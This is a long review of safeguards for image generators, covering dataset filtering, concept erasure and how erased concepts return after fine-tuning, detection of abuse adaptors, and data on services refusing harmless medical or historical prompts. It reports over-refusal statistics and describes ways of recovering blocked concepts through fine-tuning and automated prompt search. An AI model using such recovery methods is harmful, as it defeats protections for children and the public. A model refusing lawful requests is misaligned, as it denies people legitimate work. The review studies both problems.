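Borderline images are harder to exclude. A photograph of someone in a small swimsuit may pass all four judges and still show the model most of a naked body. A model that then draws slightly more nudity than such pictures show produces something it never saw, but it hardly combines separate concepts the way Okawa and colleagues' model combined colour and shape.

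The remainder also appeared after training on real photographs, so it isn't peculiar to training on generated images. It isn't clear why the rate went up. The researchers filtered the photographs only with LlavaGuard, and unsafe images that it missed may have contributed. The photographs may also have made the model's pictures more realistic, and the judge therefore more likely to label them unsafe.

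Replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP reduced the rate from 14.7% to 9.6%, so the text encoder matters. The researchers also looked for a single "unsafe direction" in the original encoder's output. They averaged its codes for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, took the difference between the two averages, and removed that direction while the model generated images. The rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference that could easily be chance. This rules out the explanation that unsafe meaning lies along that single direction, but an encoder can represent unsafe meanings in many directions at once.

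The encoder and composition explanations may be largely the same, since the encoder's output can guide the denoiser to combine familiar things. Given a prompt for a wounded soldier, an encoder trained on text about war may produce a code close to those for red liquid, torn cloth and a man lying down, all of which the denoiser can draw. SafeCLIP would then help by weakening the encoder's signal for this combination, even though the denoiser could still draw each part.

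Judge error is the most serious gap in the controls. All four judges flagged pictures from the 0% model as unsafe, but the share they flagged ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. All four also flagged more pictures from full-sized models trained on more unsafe data, so the effect of filtering is probably real. Their agreement on this trend is much weaker evidence of how many pictures still flagged after filtering are truly unsafe.

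One of the study's own results gives a reason for doubt. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the pictures from the 0% model, about twice as many as at the end. A partly trained model is unlikely to be better than a finished one at composing violent or sexual scenes, so it is more likely that the judge misclassified malformed bodies and smeared colours as injuries or nudity. The researchers saw something similar when they fine-tuned a model for too long and the judge flagged its distorted pictures. The rate of about 1% on harmless prompts doesn't rule this out, since a distorted picture of a fight is much easier to mistake for gore than a distorted picture of a teapot. People could check this by looking at a sample of the flagged pictures from the finished 0% model.

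The broad definition also affects what the 16.6% means. Nudity and sexual content account for about five of those points, violence, weapons and drugs for nearly eight, and disasters for another 1.4. Composition is a convincing explanation for these last categories, since a model can draw a house on fire after seeing houses and fires, or a man with a knife after seeing men and kitchens. But this doesn't show that a model can rebuild something as visually specific as a naked body.

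The best evidence for composition comes from fine-tuning. The researchers trained the finished 0% model further on about 3,100 attractive images that all four judges had rated safe, and its rate of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%. The model trained on 5% unsafe images had almost the same rate before fine-tuning. The SafeCLIP version's rate rose by a similar amount, so the change probably happened in the denoiser. The new images can't have taught the model much about unsafe subjects, but they probably helped it draw everything more convincingly, including combinations it had previously drawn too badly for the judge to recognise. Fine-tuning also made the models trained on unsafe images less safe. The 0% model remained safer than they were, so filtering kept some of its benefit.

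### Who ran the study, and what they did not test

Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which provided some of the computing. The company's FLUX image generators made many of the training images. The company has an interest in the conclusion that filtering alone isn't enough, since Black Forest Labs (2026) promotes the measures it applies after training, which it says reduce vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% before release. But the finding that filtering helps, with almost no change in standard quality scores, puts pressure on every developer to filter more. The team has released its models, pictures and safety labels to researchers, who can check the results.

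The study did not test any category of illegal content. Friedrich and colleagues say they could not legally have trained or tested a model on such material, and that their rates are not evidence about whether any generator produces it.

They also didn't test composition directly, which would have meant removing only one part of a harmful combination from the training data and checking whether the model could still draw the whole. Their filter removed complete examples from all nine categories and left the parts in place. Creţu and colleagues came closer by filtering out images of children, one of the parts a model could combine into child sexual abuse material, which no developer may allow.

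## How hard is it to put the concept back?

Creţu and colleagues filtered pictures of children out of two training sets, then measured how easily the resulting generators could still draw a child wearing glasses, a combination the filter should prevent. This was a harmless proxy for CSAM, which they could not legally or ethically test. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable people are and whether they look like children.

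### What the filter missed

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of detecting children on about 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned images. A model that used only the image found 88% of the pictures of children, and one that used only the caption found 59%. The best method used both, along with a long list of keywords. It found 93.9%, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed people but no child, partly because it matched keywords inside longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

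Even a detection rate of 93.9% leaves many pictures in a large dataset. The researchers' copy of CC3M held 2,267,817 images. About 41.9% of them show people, 16.9% of those show a child, and the filter misses 6.1% of the pictures of children:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

The filter removed 27.2% of the dataset, or about 617,000 images. At most about 151,000 of those showed a child, so roughly three out of four were false alarms.

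The other dataset, LAION-Face, contains 34.3 million pictures with human faces. Running the most accurate detector on it would have cost too much, so the researchers used the same filter as for CC3M. It found 87.3% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000 of them in the data. The same kind of filter would miss millions of such pictures in a dataset of billions of images.

### How many tries it takes

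For each dataset, Creţu and colleagues trained one generator on all the images and another on the filtered ones, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the images. More than 1,100 people then rated how confident they were that a generated image showed a child wearing glasses, from −3 (very confident that it didn't) to 3 (very confident that it did). Ratings of 1 or more counted as a success.

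The researchers turned these ratings into a measure of difficulty. If each query succeeds with probability r, the chance that n queries all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The difficulty is the smallest number of queries, n, that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. If 23% of queries succeed, that chance is 1 − 0.77¹¹ = 94.4% after 11 queries and 95.7% after 12, so the difficulty is 12. Any success rate between roughly 22% and 24% gives the same difficulty.

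The filtered CC3M model needed 12 queries and the filtered LAION-Face model needed 9, which corresponds to a success rate of 28% to 31%. An automated search for better prompts, which doesn't require access to the models' parameters, lowered the query counts to 9 and 7.

Creţu and colleagues propose judging a safeguard by the total time that misuse would take:

time to adapt the model + time per query × number of queries

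A developer might want it to take more than 20 years of querying to get the removed concept from a model. If each picture takes ten seconds, 12 queries take two minutes. To meet the 20-year target at that speed, a model that nobody had adapted could produce the concept on only about one query in 21 million.

The filter lowered raters' confidence by more than two points on the seven-point scale, and the people in the successful pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 without the filter. Raters can easily mistake a young adult for a 15-year-old, and they only had to be slightly confident for a picture to count. Some of the successes may therefore have shown adults, in which case the query counts understate the filter's protection somewhat.

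Creţu and colleagues take the lower count for LAION-Face as a sign that filtering would work even less well for commercial models, which learn from far more data. But the filter also missed a larger share of the children in LAION-Face than in CC3M, and images of children made up about 2.1% of the images left after filtering, compared with 0.6% for CC3M. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

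### A filter that misses nothing

Someone who has the model's parameters can also fine-tune it. After brief fine-tuning, the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more queries than the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model needed only one more. The filter still had some effect, since the children in the pictures looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models.

The thousands of pictures that the filter missed might explain this. To find out what a perfect filter would achieve, Creţu and colleagues looked for a concept that could not have been in an existing model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon released in November 2022, after Stability AI had finished training Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tried Sprigatito's name and 20 descriptions of the character, but the model never generated it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito,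 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses.

The name might have helped, because "gatito" is Spanish for "kitten". The researchers repeated the test with its letters scrambled. Fine-tuning the denoiser alone brought the character into the model, but the model could not reliably add the glasses. When they also fine-tuned the text encoder, 85 of 100 images were successful.

The failed prompts suggest that a description can't easily produce a specific character the model has never seen, which is encouraging for filtering. But the fine-tuning result shows how easily a model can learn a concept it never had, so even a concept that a developer has truly removed could quickly return to an open-weight model.

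This was a small test with a single character, and one of the researchers judged the pictures. Sprigatito also looks like a cat, so the model only had to learn how it differs from one. A concept with less in common with the training data could take longer to teach.

### Mothers, playgrounds and the limits of the proxy

Filtering out pictures of children also removed much related content. Creţu and colleagues generated 50 pictures of a mother and 50 of a playground with each model. Filtering made the mothers look 12.5 years older in the CC3M model's pictures and 8.8 years older in the LAION-Face model's. More of the LAION-Face model's mothers also appeared as paintings or dolls.

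The filtered LAION-Face model had trouble generating playgrounds, and raters' confidence that they were looking at one fell by 2.3 points. The filtered CC3M model showed no clear change. This is probably because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children. More than half of the pictures in CC3M contain no people, so enough empty playgrounds remained after filtering.

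A filter with fewer false alarms prevented the change in the mothers' age on LAION-Face, but on CC3M it led to worse images of playgrounds and made the mothers look more stylised. Most of these effects did not show up in a standard score for overall image quality, which changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons.

The proxy also limits what the study can show about CSAM. Glasses are a small object that always sits in the same place, while nudity changes the appearance of the whole body. Most of the test pictures showed faces, and any bodies were clothed. Creţu and colleagues accept that a model's abilities may differ between the two concepts and that they have no lawful way to check.

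The study also tested filtering without any other safeguard. If someone using a hosted service needs a dozen attempts, the company has a dozen chances to notice and close the account. Creţu and colleagues warn that a determined person could use several accounts, but they did not measure how much protection filtering and account monitoring would provide together.

### Erased concepts that return by accident

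In the Pokémon test, the fine-tuning pictures showed the model what to draw. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, instead fine-tuned edited models on pictures that did not contain the erased concept. They tested seven editing methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE.

Of the other four methods, SDD and EraseDiff train the model to stop responding to the concept's name, as ESD does. SalUn and SHS look for the parameters that matter most to the concept and retrain those.

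The researchers erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the edited model on pictures of ten other celebrities. In a separate experiment, they erased cars, ships and birds and used pictures of such things as trout, bees and roses. In a third, they tried to erase hateful, violent, harassing and self-harm content, then fine-tuned on pictures made from harmless prompts. The table shows how often automatic classifiers found the unwanted concept before and after the fine-tuning:

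| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 36% | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| SHS | 8% → 89% | 40% → 100% | 40% → 85% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

Training a model on pictures of ten celebrities can't teach it what a different actor looks like, so when an erased actor's face returned after this training, the information about it must have survived the edit. This is stronger evidence of hiding than most recovery experiments provide, because the testers did not supply the concept. The evidence is weaker for unsafe content, since a model could assemble some violent scenes from ordinary parts.

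Erased concepts could also return quickly. In one test with MACE, erased celebrities began to reappear after 20 training steps. Results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar, with the rate for celebrities rising from 29% to 93% after ESD. Iron Man, the only fictional character in the study, returned less often. He appeared in no more than 37% of the pictures after any of the seven methods, and did not return at all after UCE.

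Some of the small changes in the table don't show that an edit was robust, because SalUn had barely erased the objects and UCE had left most of the unsafe content. But UCE had erased the celebrities almost completely, and they stayed erased.

That seems to conflict with the earlier experiments in which testers recovered concepts from models edited with UCE. The difference may lie in the fine-tuning data. UCE redirects a celebrity's name to something general, such as "a person". Fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities doesn't push the model to undo that, but deliberately fine-tuning on the erased concept does. An edit can therefore reliably hide a concept from ordinary users without stopping someone who is trying to recover it.

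In less than 1% of the tests, an erased concept appeared when nobody had asked for it. For instance, a fine-tuned model might draw a car when prompted for an aeroplane. This never happened with three of the seven methods.

### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect by the directions in which training changes the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the edit worked by changing the first. Each step of harmless fine-tuning then moves the first parameter by 0.2 and the second by 1. Most of the change is in the second parameter, but after ten steps the first has moved by 2, which may be enough to undo the edit.

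The researchers analysed this mathematically for a much simpler, linear denoiser. They conclude that a concept must return to some degree whenever the directions of fine-tuning overlap with those of the concept. Their formula supports a narrower claim, because it uses the smallest overlap among all the fine-tuning directions. If even one of those directions doesn't overlap with the concept, the formula doesn't guarantee that the concept will return at all. The analysis helps explain how unrelated training can restore a concept, but it doesn't prove that this has to happen in a real generator.

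Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that suppressed content can reappear after fine-tuning on harmless images. It adds that some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models without seeing the parameters, so the problem isn't confined to open-weight models. Customers who only want a model to draw their products may weaken its safeguards without knowing it. Filtered models can also be affected. In Friedrich and colleagues' cleanest model, fine-tuning on harmless images raised the rate of unsafe pictures by 8.7 percentage points.

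### Edits designed to survive retraining

Developers have started designing edits to withstand later fine-tuning. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, ResAlign. Ordinary erasure methods check how the model behaves immediately after the edit. ResAlign also estimates how the model would behave after someone fine-tuned it, and adjusts the edit to keep that later model safe.

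Running a full round of fine-tuning at every step of the edit would take too long, so ResAlign uses an approximation called a Moreau envelope. It looks for parameters that suit the new training data without moving far from where they started. Suppose the edit has set a parameter to 0, and the new data would be best served by a value of 4. The approximation looks for the value x that minimises

(x − 4)² + (x − 0)²

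The answer is 2, halfway between them. The program then checks whether the model would be safe with the parameter at 2 as well as at 0. ResAlign repeats this for many plausible kinds of fine-tuning, so the protection doesn't depend on guessing exactly how a user will fine-tune the model.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) takes a geometric approach that fits Suriyakumar and colleagues' explanation. The method adds a step after the edit. This step uses concepts that look like the erased one to find the directions of change most likely to bring that concept back, then removes those directions from its updates. For example, if the direction to avoid is (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

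The same paper describes a more drastic method, Meta-Unlearning, which simulates attacks while it edits the model. It prepares the model so that any attempt to reteach the erased concept also destroys related harmless concepts, and with them some of the features the model would need to relearn it. The method takes a lot of memory and computing power.

These methods try to do more than remove information. Removal alone can't make a model slower to learn a concept than a model that never had it, and the Pokémon test suggests that a model can quickly learn a concept it never had. Stronger protection has to interfere with learning itself, which could also hinder people who fine-tune for harmless reasons. The protection also applies only to the model that received it, so someone could use a different open-weight generator.

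### A contrast from language models

Filtering has held up better against fine-tuning in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand.

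Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of information involved. A modest set of pictures can show nearly all of what Sprigatito looks like, and a generator can already draw fur, eyes and leaves. Technical knowledge of a scientific field consists of many separate facts, and learning some of them doesn't supply the rest. If this is right, filtering protects best against concepts that take a lot of detail to teach, and few visual concepts need that much.

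The language models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, much as an image editor can work from an uploaded photograph.

### Checking a model without making a picture

Developers normally check whether a model has lost a concept by asking the model to generate it, but the law in many countries prevents this for CSAM. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) explain that trying to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions, whatever the tester's intention and even if the attempt fails. Vinith Suriyakumar, who also led the work on accidental returns, did this study with colleagues from MIT, Boston University and Thorn.

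They concentrate on adaptors because the files are small and easy for offenders to exchange. The model-sharing platform CivitAI reports that users train hundreds of thousands of adaptors in a month. It relies on users and outside organisations to report the harmful ones. Reports of AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

The team's method, Gaussian probing, examines how an adaptor changes the activity inside a generator. The program attaches the adaptor, feeds the denoiser random noise without a prompt, and records the activity in chosen layers over a series of steps. It never turns the result into a picture. It then averages the activity in each part of a layer over all the steps and noise samples, and these averages together form a signature for the adaptor.

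The researchers trained and tested a simple classifier to tell harmful adaptors from others by their signatures. They used ordinary and adult-content adaptors from CivitAI, and CSAM adaptors that stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. The researchers did not possess any CSAM or train any adaptors on it.

The classifier found every CSAM adaptor in the test, but the samples were small. The last column shows how high the true miss rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such a perfect result:

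| Generator | CSAM adaptors tested | Found | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | up to 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | up to 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | up to 4% |

False alarms were uncommon. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary adaptors for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX.1-dev. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult-content adaptors, though the researchers suspect that the creators of some of these had used abuse material.

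Even a low false-positive rate can produce many wrong flags on a large platform. Wrongly flagged adaptors are harder to resolve than wrongly flagged pictures, because a trained reviewer can judge a picture by looking at it but can't lawfully test an adaptor by generating images with it.

The classifier might also have learned something other than content. The CSAM adaptors came from different sources than the rest, and the researchers withhold the details for security reasons. If the creators of the two groups also trained their adaptors differently, the classifier could have learned to detect those training differences.

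The researchers disguised adult-content adaptors without changing what they do, then measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random adult-content adaptor above a random ordinary one. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for a classifier that read the raw parameters, but rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94, for Gaussian probing. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that Gaussian probing depends less on how someone trained an adaptor. However, the test covered only one disguise, and the researchers did not report the same test for CSAM.

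Suriyakumar and colleagues designed the method to detect adaptors trained directly on harmful material. It doesn't cover harmful abilities that arise when people combine several adaptors or merge models. It also doesn't assess a base model, so a developer can't use it to check whether filtering or editing has stopped the original generator from composing CSAM. To test that, researchers still depend on proxies such as images of children wearing glasses.

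A change in the law could allow a more direct check. In November 2025, the British government announced plans to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such material. Authorised testers could examine a base model before release, while the developer can still change or withhold it.

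## What removal costs in pictures of medicine, history and the news

A surgeon may want a picture of a breast after a mastectomy, a history teacher one of a slave ship, and a news editor one of a bombed street. All three are lawful, but each shows something that developers try to keep out of their models' output, such as nudity, cruelty or destruction, so a safeguard can block it by mistake.

### How a lawful picture gets lost

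A data filter can drop lawful pictures from the training data along with the unwanted ones. Editing a trained model can weaken concepts that resemble the erased one. A hosted service can refuse a request that its model could have fulfilled.

Refusals are the easiest losses to notice and reverse, because the user sees them and the company can change its rules quickly. A filtered or edited model usually returns a picture anyway, and a user who doesn't know the subject may not realise if it's wrong.

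An invented example shows why filters do the most harm to rare uses. Suppose a training set contains 10 million pictures of clothed people, 2 million pornographic pictures and 5,000 clinical photographs of naked bodies. A nudity filter catches 95% of the pornography. It also flags 1% of the pictures of clothed people and 80% of the clinical photographs, because they too show bare skin.

| Kind of picture | Before filtering | Dropped | Left |
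|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed people | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Pornography | 2,000,000 | 1,900,000 | 100,000 |
| Clinical nudity | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The developer would probably not notice the problem. Clinical photographs make up only 0.2% of the dropped pictures, so a random sample of 100 would have about an 82% chance of containing none. The model loses very little of what it could learn about clothed people but most of the clinical material.

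If the clinical photographs covered 20 conditions equally, each condition would go from 250 pictures to 50. Verma and colleagues estimated that large generators need roughly 200 to 600 pictures to imitate a particular face or style. Medical conditions may need more or fewer, but if the threshold were similar, the generator would have too few pictures to learn any of the 20. Giving the remaining pictures more weight in training, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, can't replace the variety in the 200 pictures per condition that the filter removed. A detachable branch like the one in *Pristine Models* might preserve the lighting and the examination room, but it would separate out the anatomy if the developer had restricted nudity.

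### Subjects close to an erased concept

Editing a model can cause a similar loss without changing its training data. Erasing one dog breed makes a model worse at drawing others, and Shi and colleagues found the same with flowers. After MACE erased the alpine sea holly, a classifier recognised other flowers in only 59% of pictures. Upman and colleagues attribute this kind of damage to features that concepts share, such as brushwork common to different painters or the general structure of a face. Clinical and pornographic pictures of a body also share many features, so an edit against nudity could damage both.

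In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) studied this problem in text encoders. They trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe phrases from ordinary harmless ones. It caught 94.5% of unsafe phrases it had not seen before and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary ones. But it flagged 27.0% of harmless phrases about sensitive subjects, including medical emergencies, historical conflicts and combat sports.

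Some safeguards subtract "unsafe" directions from the encoded prompt. Suppose two numbers describe a scene, the first for violence and the second for a Victorian setting. A Victorian battlefield is (3, 2) and a Victorian tea party is (0, 2). Subtracting violence turns the battlefield into (0, 2), the same numbers as the tea party.

Real encoders spread unsafe meanings over many directions. Park and colleagues used 30 unsafe phrases for each of seven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm. A single category took up about 22 directions, and all seven took up about 187. A safeguard that subtracts only a few directions misses much of the unsafe material, but subtracting many also distorts harmless prompts. In their tests, phrases about the sensitive subjects changed more than ordinary phrases, and the damage grew as they removed more directions.

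These measurements were made on encoded text, so they don't show how much worse the pictures would be. They also apply most directly to safeguards like SAFREE, which subtract directions, and less to edits to the denoiser. Park and colleagues propose a more selective method, CALM, which compares each prompt with matched pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases and leaves the prompt unchanged if it is no closer to the unsafe phrases than to the harmless ones. In their main comparison, however, they measured its effect on harmless pictures using captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs that contains little medicine or history.

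### Why standard quality scores miss the loss

The same weakness affects the main experiment on filtering. Friedrich and colleagues reported that filtering did not measurably reduce quality, based on 30,000 pictures that each model made from COCO captions. The fully filtered model had an FID of 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9. Their scores for matching the caption were 0.261 and 0.260, respectively.

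But COCO captions rarely include what the filter removed, such as nudity, violence, weapons and disasters. If 30 of the 30,000 captions described a wound and the filtered model failed on all of them, the other 99.9% of the test would be unaffected. The researchers also report that quality scores on the pictures from their safety test agreed with the COCO results, but 90% of the prompts in that test were attempts to get unsafe pictures, so the scores can't show whether the model still draws a lawful picture of a wound well.

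The size of the loss also depends on the definition of "unsafe". LlavaGuard, which Friedrich and colleagues used for their main filter, flagged 1.2% of the training images, but LlamaGuard-3, another of their four classifiers, flagged 12.8%, or about a million. A developer who chose LlamaGuard-3 would discard about ten times as many images, and the published quality comparison does not include a model filtered that strictly.

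*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual scores can miss losses even in everyday pictures. The paper uses TIFA, which checks each picture against specific questions, such as how many vases it shows and what colour they are. DES, a safety method that retrains the text encoder, improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and lowered the caption-matching score only from 26.5 to 25.5. But the TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, and accuracy on prompts about food fell by 13%. AdvUnlearn, another safety method, scored 63.1 on TIFA.

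Yousaf and colleagues think safety training causes this by squeezing the codes for different prompts together. They measure how spread out the codes are by their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the codes for three prompts are 0, 3 and 6. The mean is 3, and the average squared distance is (9 + 0 + 9) ÷ 3 = 6. If training moves the codes to 1, 3 and 5, the average falls to about 2.7, and the prompts become harder for the denoiser to distinguish. With DES, the categories whose codes contracted most also lost the most accuracy. This is a correlation, but when the researchers added a penalty for contraction and another for changing which prompts were close together, the TIFA score recovered to 75.4.

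To measure what removal does to pictures of medicine, history and the news, researchers could prompt Friedrich and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models for the same lawful pictures and have specialists score the results without knowing which model made them. This comparison could still miss part of the loss, because the generated images used to train those models may have included few accurate clinical pictures. A stronger experiment would add a known number of real clinical photographs to the training data, then train one model with the filter and one without.

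### How often services refuse harmless requests

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured refusals more directly in *OVERT*. They had a language model write prompts that sound risky but are harmless, such as a Minecraft scene in which fireworks destroy buildings. They then tested five systems on 200 prompts in each of nine categories, or 100 per category for the version of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each system refused.

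| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3 for developers | DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
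| Privacy of individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy of organisations | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |

Ordinary users would see different rates from these, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately kept prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse, and set FLUX1.1 Pro to its strictest level. The comparison between systems and categories is more useful than the absolute figures.

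Systems that refused more harmless prompts generally gave fewer unsafe responses to harmful ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused almost no harmless prompts, but only 3% of harmful ones. The trade-off varies between systems, however. Imagen 3 refused all the harmful sexual prompts and 68% of the harmless ones, while the developers' version of DALL·E 3 refused 98.5% of the harmful ones and only 34% of the harmless ones. A better way of judging requests can therefore allow many more harmless pictures with little loss of safety.

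Some refusals made little sense even as caution. Among prompts about illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 refused more of the harmless ones than of the harmful ones. For example, a prompt for a scene from a video game about drug smuggling led to a refusal, but a prompt for a realistic version did not.

Cheng and colleagues also tried having a language model reword harmless prompts to avoid refusals. For prompts related to sexual content, the ChatGPT version's refusal rate fell from 36.5% to 7.0%. But only 66% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, so a medical illustrator might get a picture that is no more useful than a refusal.

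Current services differ just as widely. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. Nano Banana 2's rate was 44.0% for prompts about race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for professions. The model refused a neutral prompt about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people all three times it was tried. Prompts from research on stereotypes mention race and religion far more often than most requests do, but prompts about history and world news do too.

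Neither benchmark separates medicine, history or news from other subjects. *InGuard* (2026) derives prompts from real images, grades them by how much pornography or gore they involve, and includes harmless prompts that come close to each risk. Researchers could apply this method to images from medical atlases, museum collections and news archives, and report a refusal rate for each field.

### What general generators do with medical pictures

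Safeguards block some medical pictures. Pasli and Yücedağ Gündoğdu (2025), in *Text to image generators for anatomical illustrations*, asked four systems to draw the liver, spleen and kidney, the same organs in a cadaver, and the genital organs. Microsoft Designer's policy blocked the cadaver and genital pictures. ChatGPT, Google's ImageFX and Craiyon produced them, but inaccurately. Across all the pictures, ImageFX scored highest, at 3.46 out of 5, and Craiyon scored 1.86.

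Image generators also refuse some prompts about mental illness. According to *Biased AI generated images of mental illness*, DALL·E 3 refused to draw a person with a severe mental illness, and Designer refused to draw a realistic psychiatric ward. The study reports no refusals of prompts about physical illness. When asked for a realistic picture of electroconvulsive therapy, one generator drew a cartoon of a woman surrounded by butterflies and flowers. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) reports that a newer system, GPT Image 2, refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

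But removing the safeguards would not be enough to produce good medical pictures, because general generators also do badly on anatomy that nudity filters aren't meant to block. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that tested generated anatomy. In one, health professionals assessed 110 DALL·E 3 pictures of normal and malformed hearts, rating 80.8% as incorrect or fabricated and 78.1% as unusable for teaching. In another, human-made illustrations of corneal transplants scored 97.1%, compared with 29.2% and 37.5% for two generators.

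These errors can be hard to notice in good-looking pictures. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, DALL·E's pictures scored 2.00 for detail and clarity, the same as the control illustrations. They scored only 0.80 for anatomical accuracy, which was still the best result of the six generators.

Pictures of breasts show a different problem. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Esthetics* describes a study in which experts assessed pictures that Craiyon made from prompts such as "beautiful breasts". They judged every picture sexually suggestive and 83% of the breasts oversized. The wording of the prompts explains some of this, but the study found no similar bias for men or for other body parts. A likely reason is that most pictures of breasts on the web are sexual. If so, leaving them all in the training data would not give a surgeon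 the pictures she needs. In the invented example above, the filter removes most of the clinical pictures but raises their share of all the nude pictures from 0.25% to about 1%. Filtering could therefore make the remaining examples less sexual on average, while leaving too few to learn from.

In dermatology, too, some images are scarce even before filtering. *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence* describes a long-standing lack of images of skin conditions on darker skin. Generated images show the same gap. In *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery*, only one of 200 medical pictures from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney showed dark skin. In *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care*, a study from October 2026, every skin-cancer picture from ChatGPT and Gemini showed white skin.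 A filter that mistook lesions for gore would make pictures of skin disease on darker skin even rarer.

None of these studies compares a model before and after a safeguard is added, so they can't show how much of the poor quality is due to removal. They also include few tests of the subjects most at risk. Of the 15 studies that Wang and colleagues list, only the one by Pasli and Yücedağ Gündoğdu was designed to test genital anatomy, and none was about wounds or skin disease. To measure the effect of removal, researchers would need to test those subjects alongside hands and hearts, using models that differ only in the filter. If the filtered model were worse at breasts and wounds but no worse at hands, the filter would be the likely cause.

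### Did a nudity filter spoil Stable Diffusion 3's anatomy?

The best-known argument about how removal affects other images began in June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open-weight model. Users soon shared pictures of people with missing, extra or tangled limbs, especially people lying on grass. Many blamed these errors on the company's filtering of nudity from the training data.

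Stability AI had said that it filtered explicit images, the distorted pictures were real, and the company later accepted that the release had fallen short of its standards. These facts are part of the case against the filter, but they do not establish that it caused the distortions.

The rest is plausible conjecture. Nude pictures show how limbs join the body, which clothes often hide. Many also show people lying down, which is less common in ordinary photographs. A filter that removed most pictures of people lying down could leave a model able to draw someone standing but not someone lying on a lawn.

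Other causes are possible. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was smaller than the largest version the company had developed, and it differed from earlier models in design and training as well as data. Distorted bodies are also common in other generators. Wang and colleagues describe a test of 240 photorealistic pictures of people made by DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, in which the generators had particular difficulty with hands and groups. A nudity filter can't easily explain badly drawn hands, since most pictures of clothed people show bare hands.

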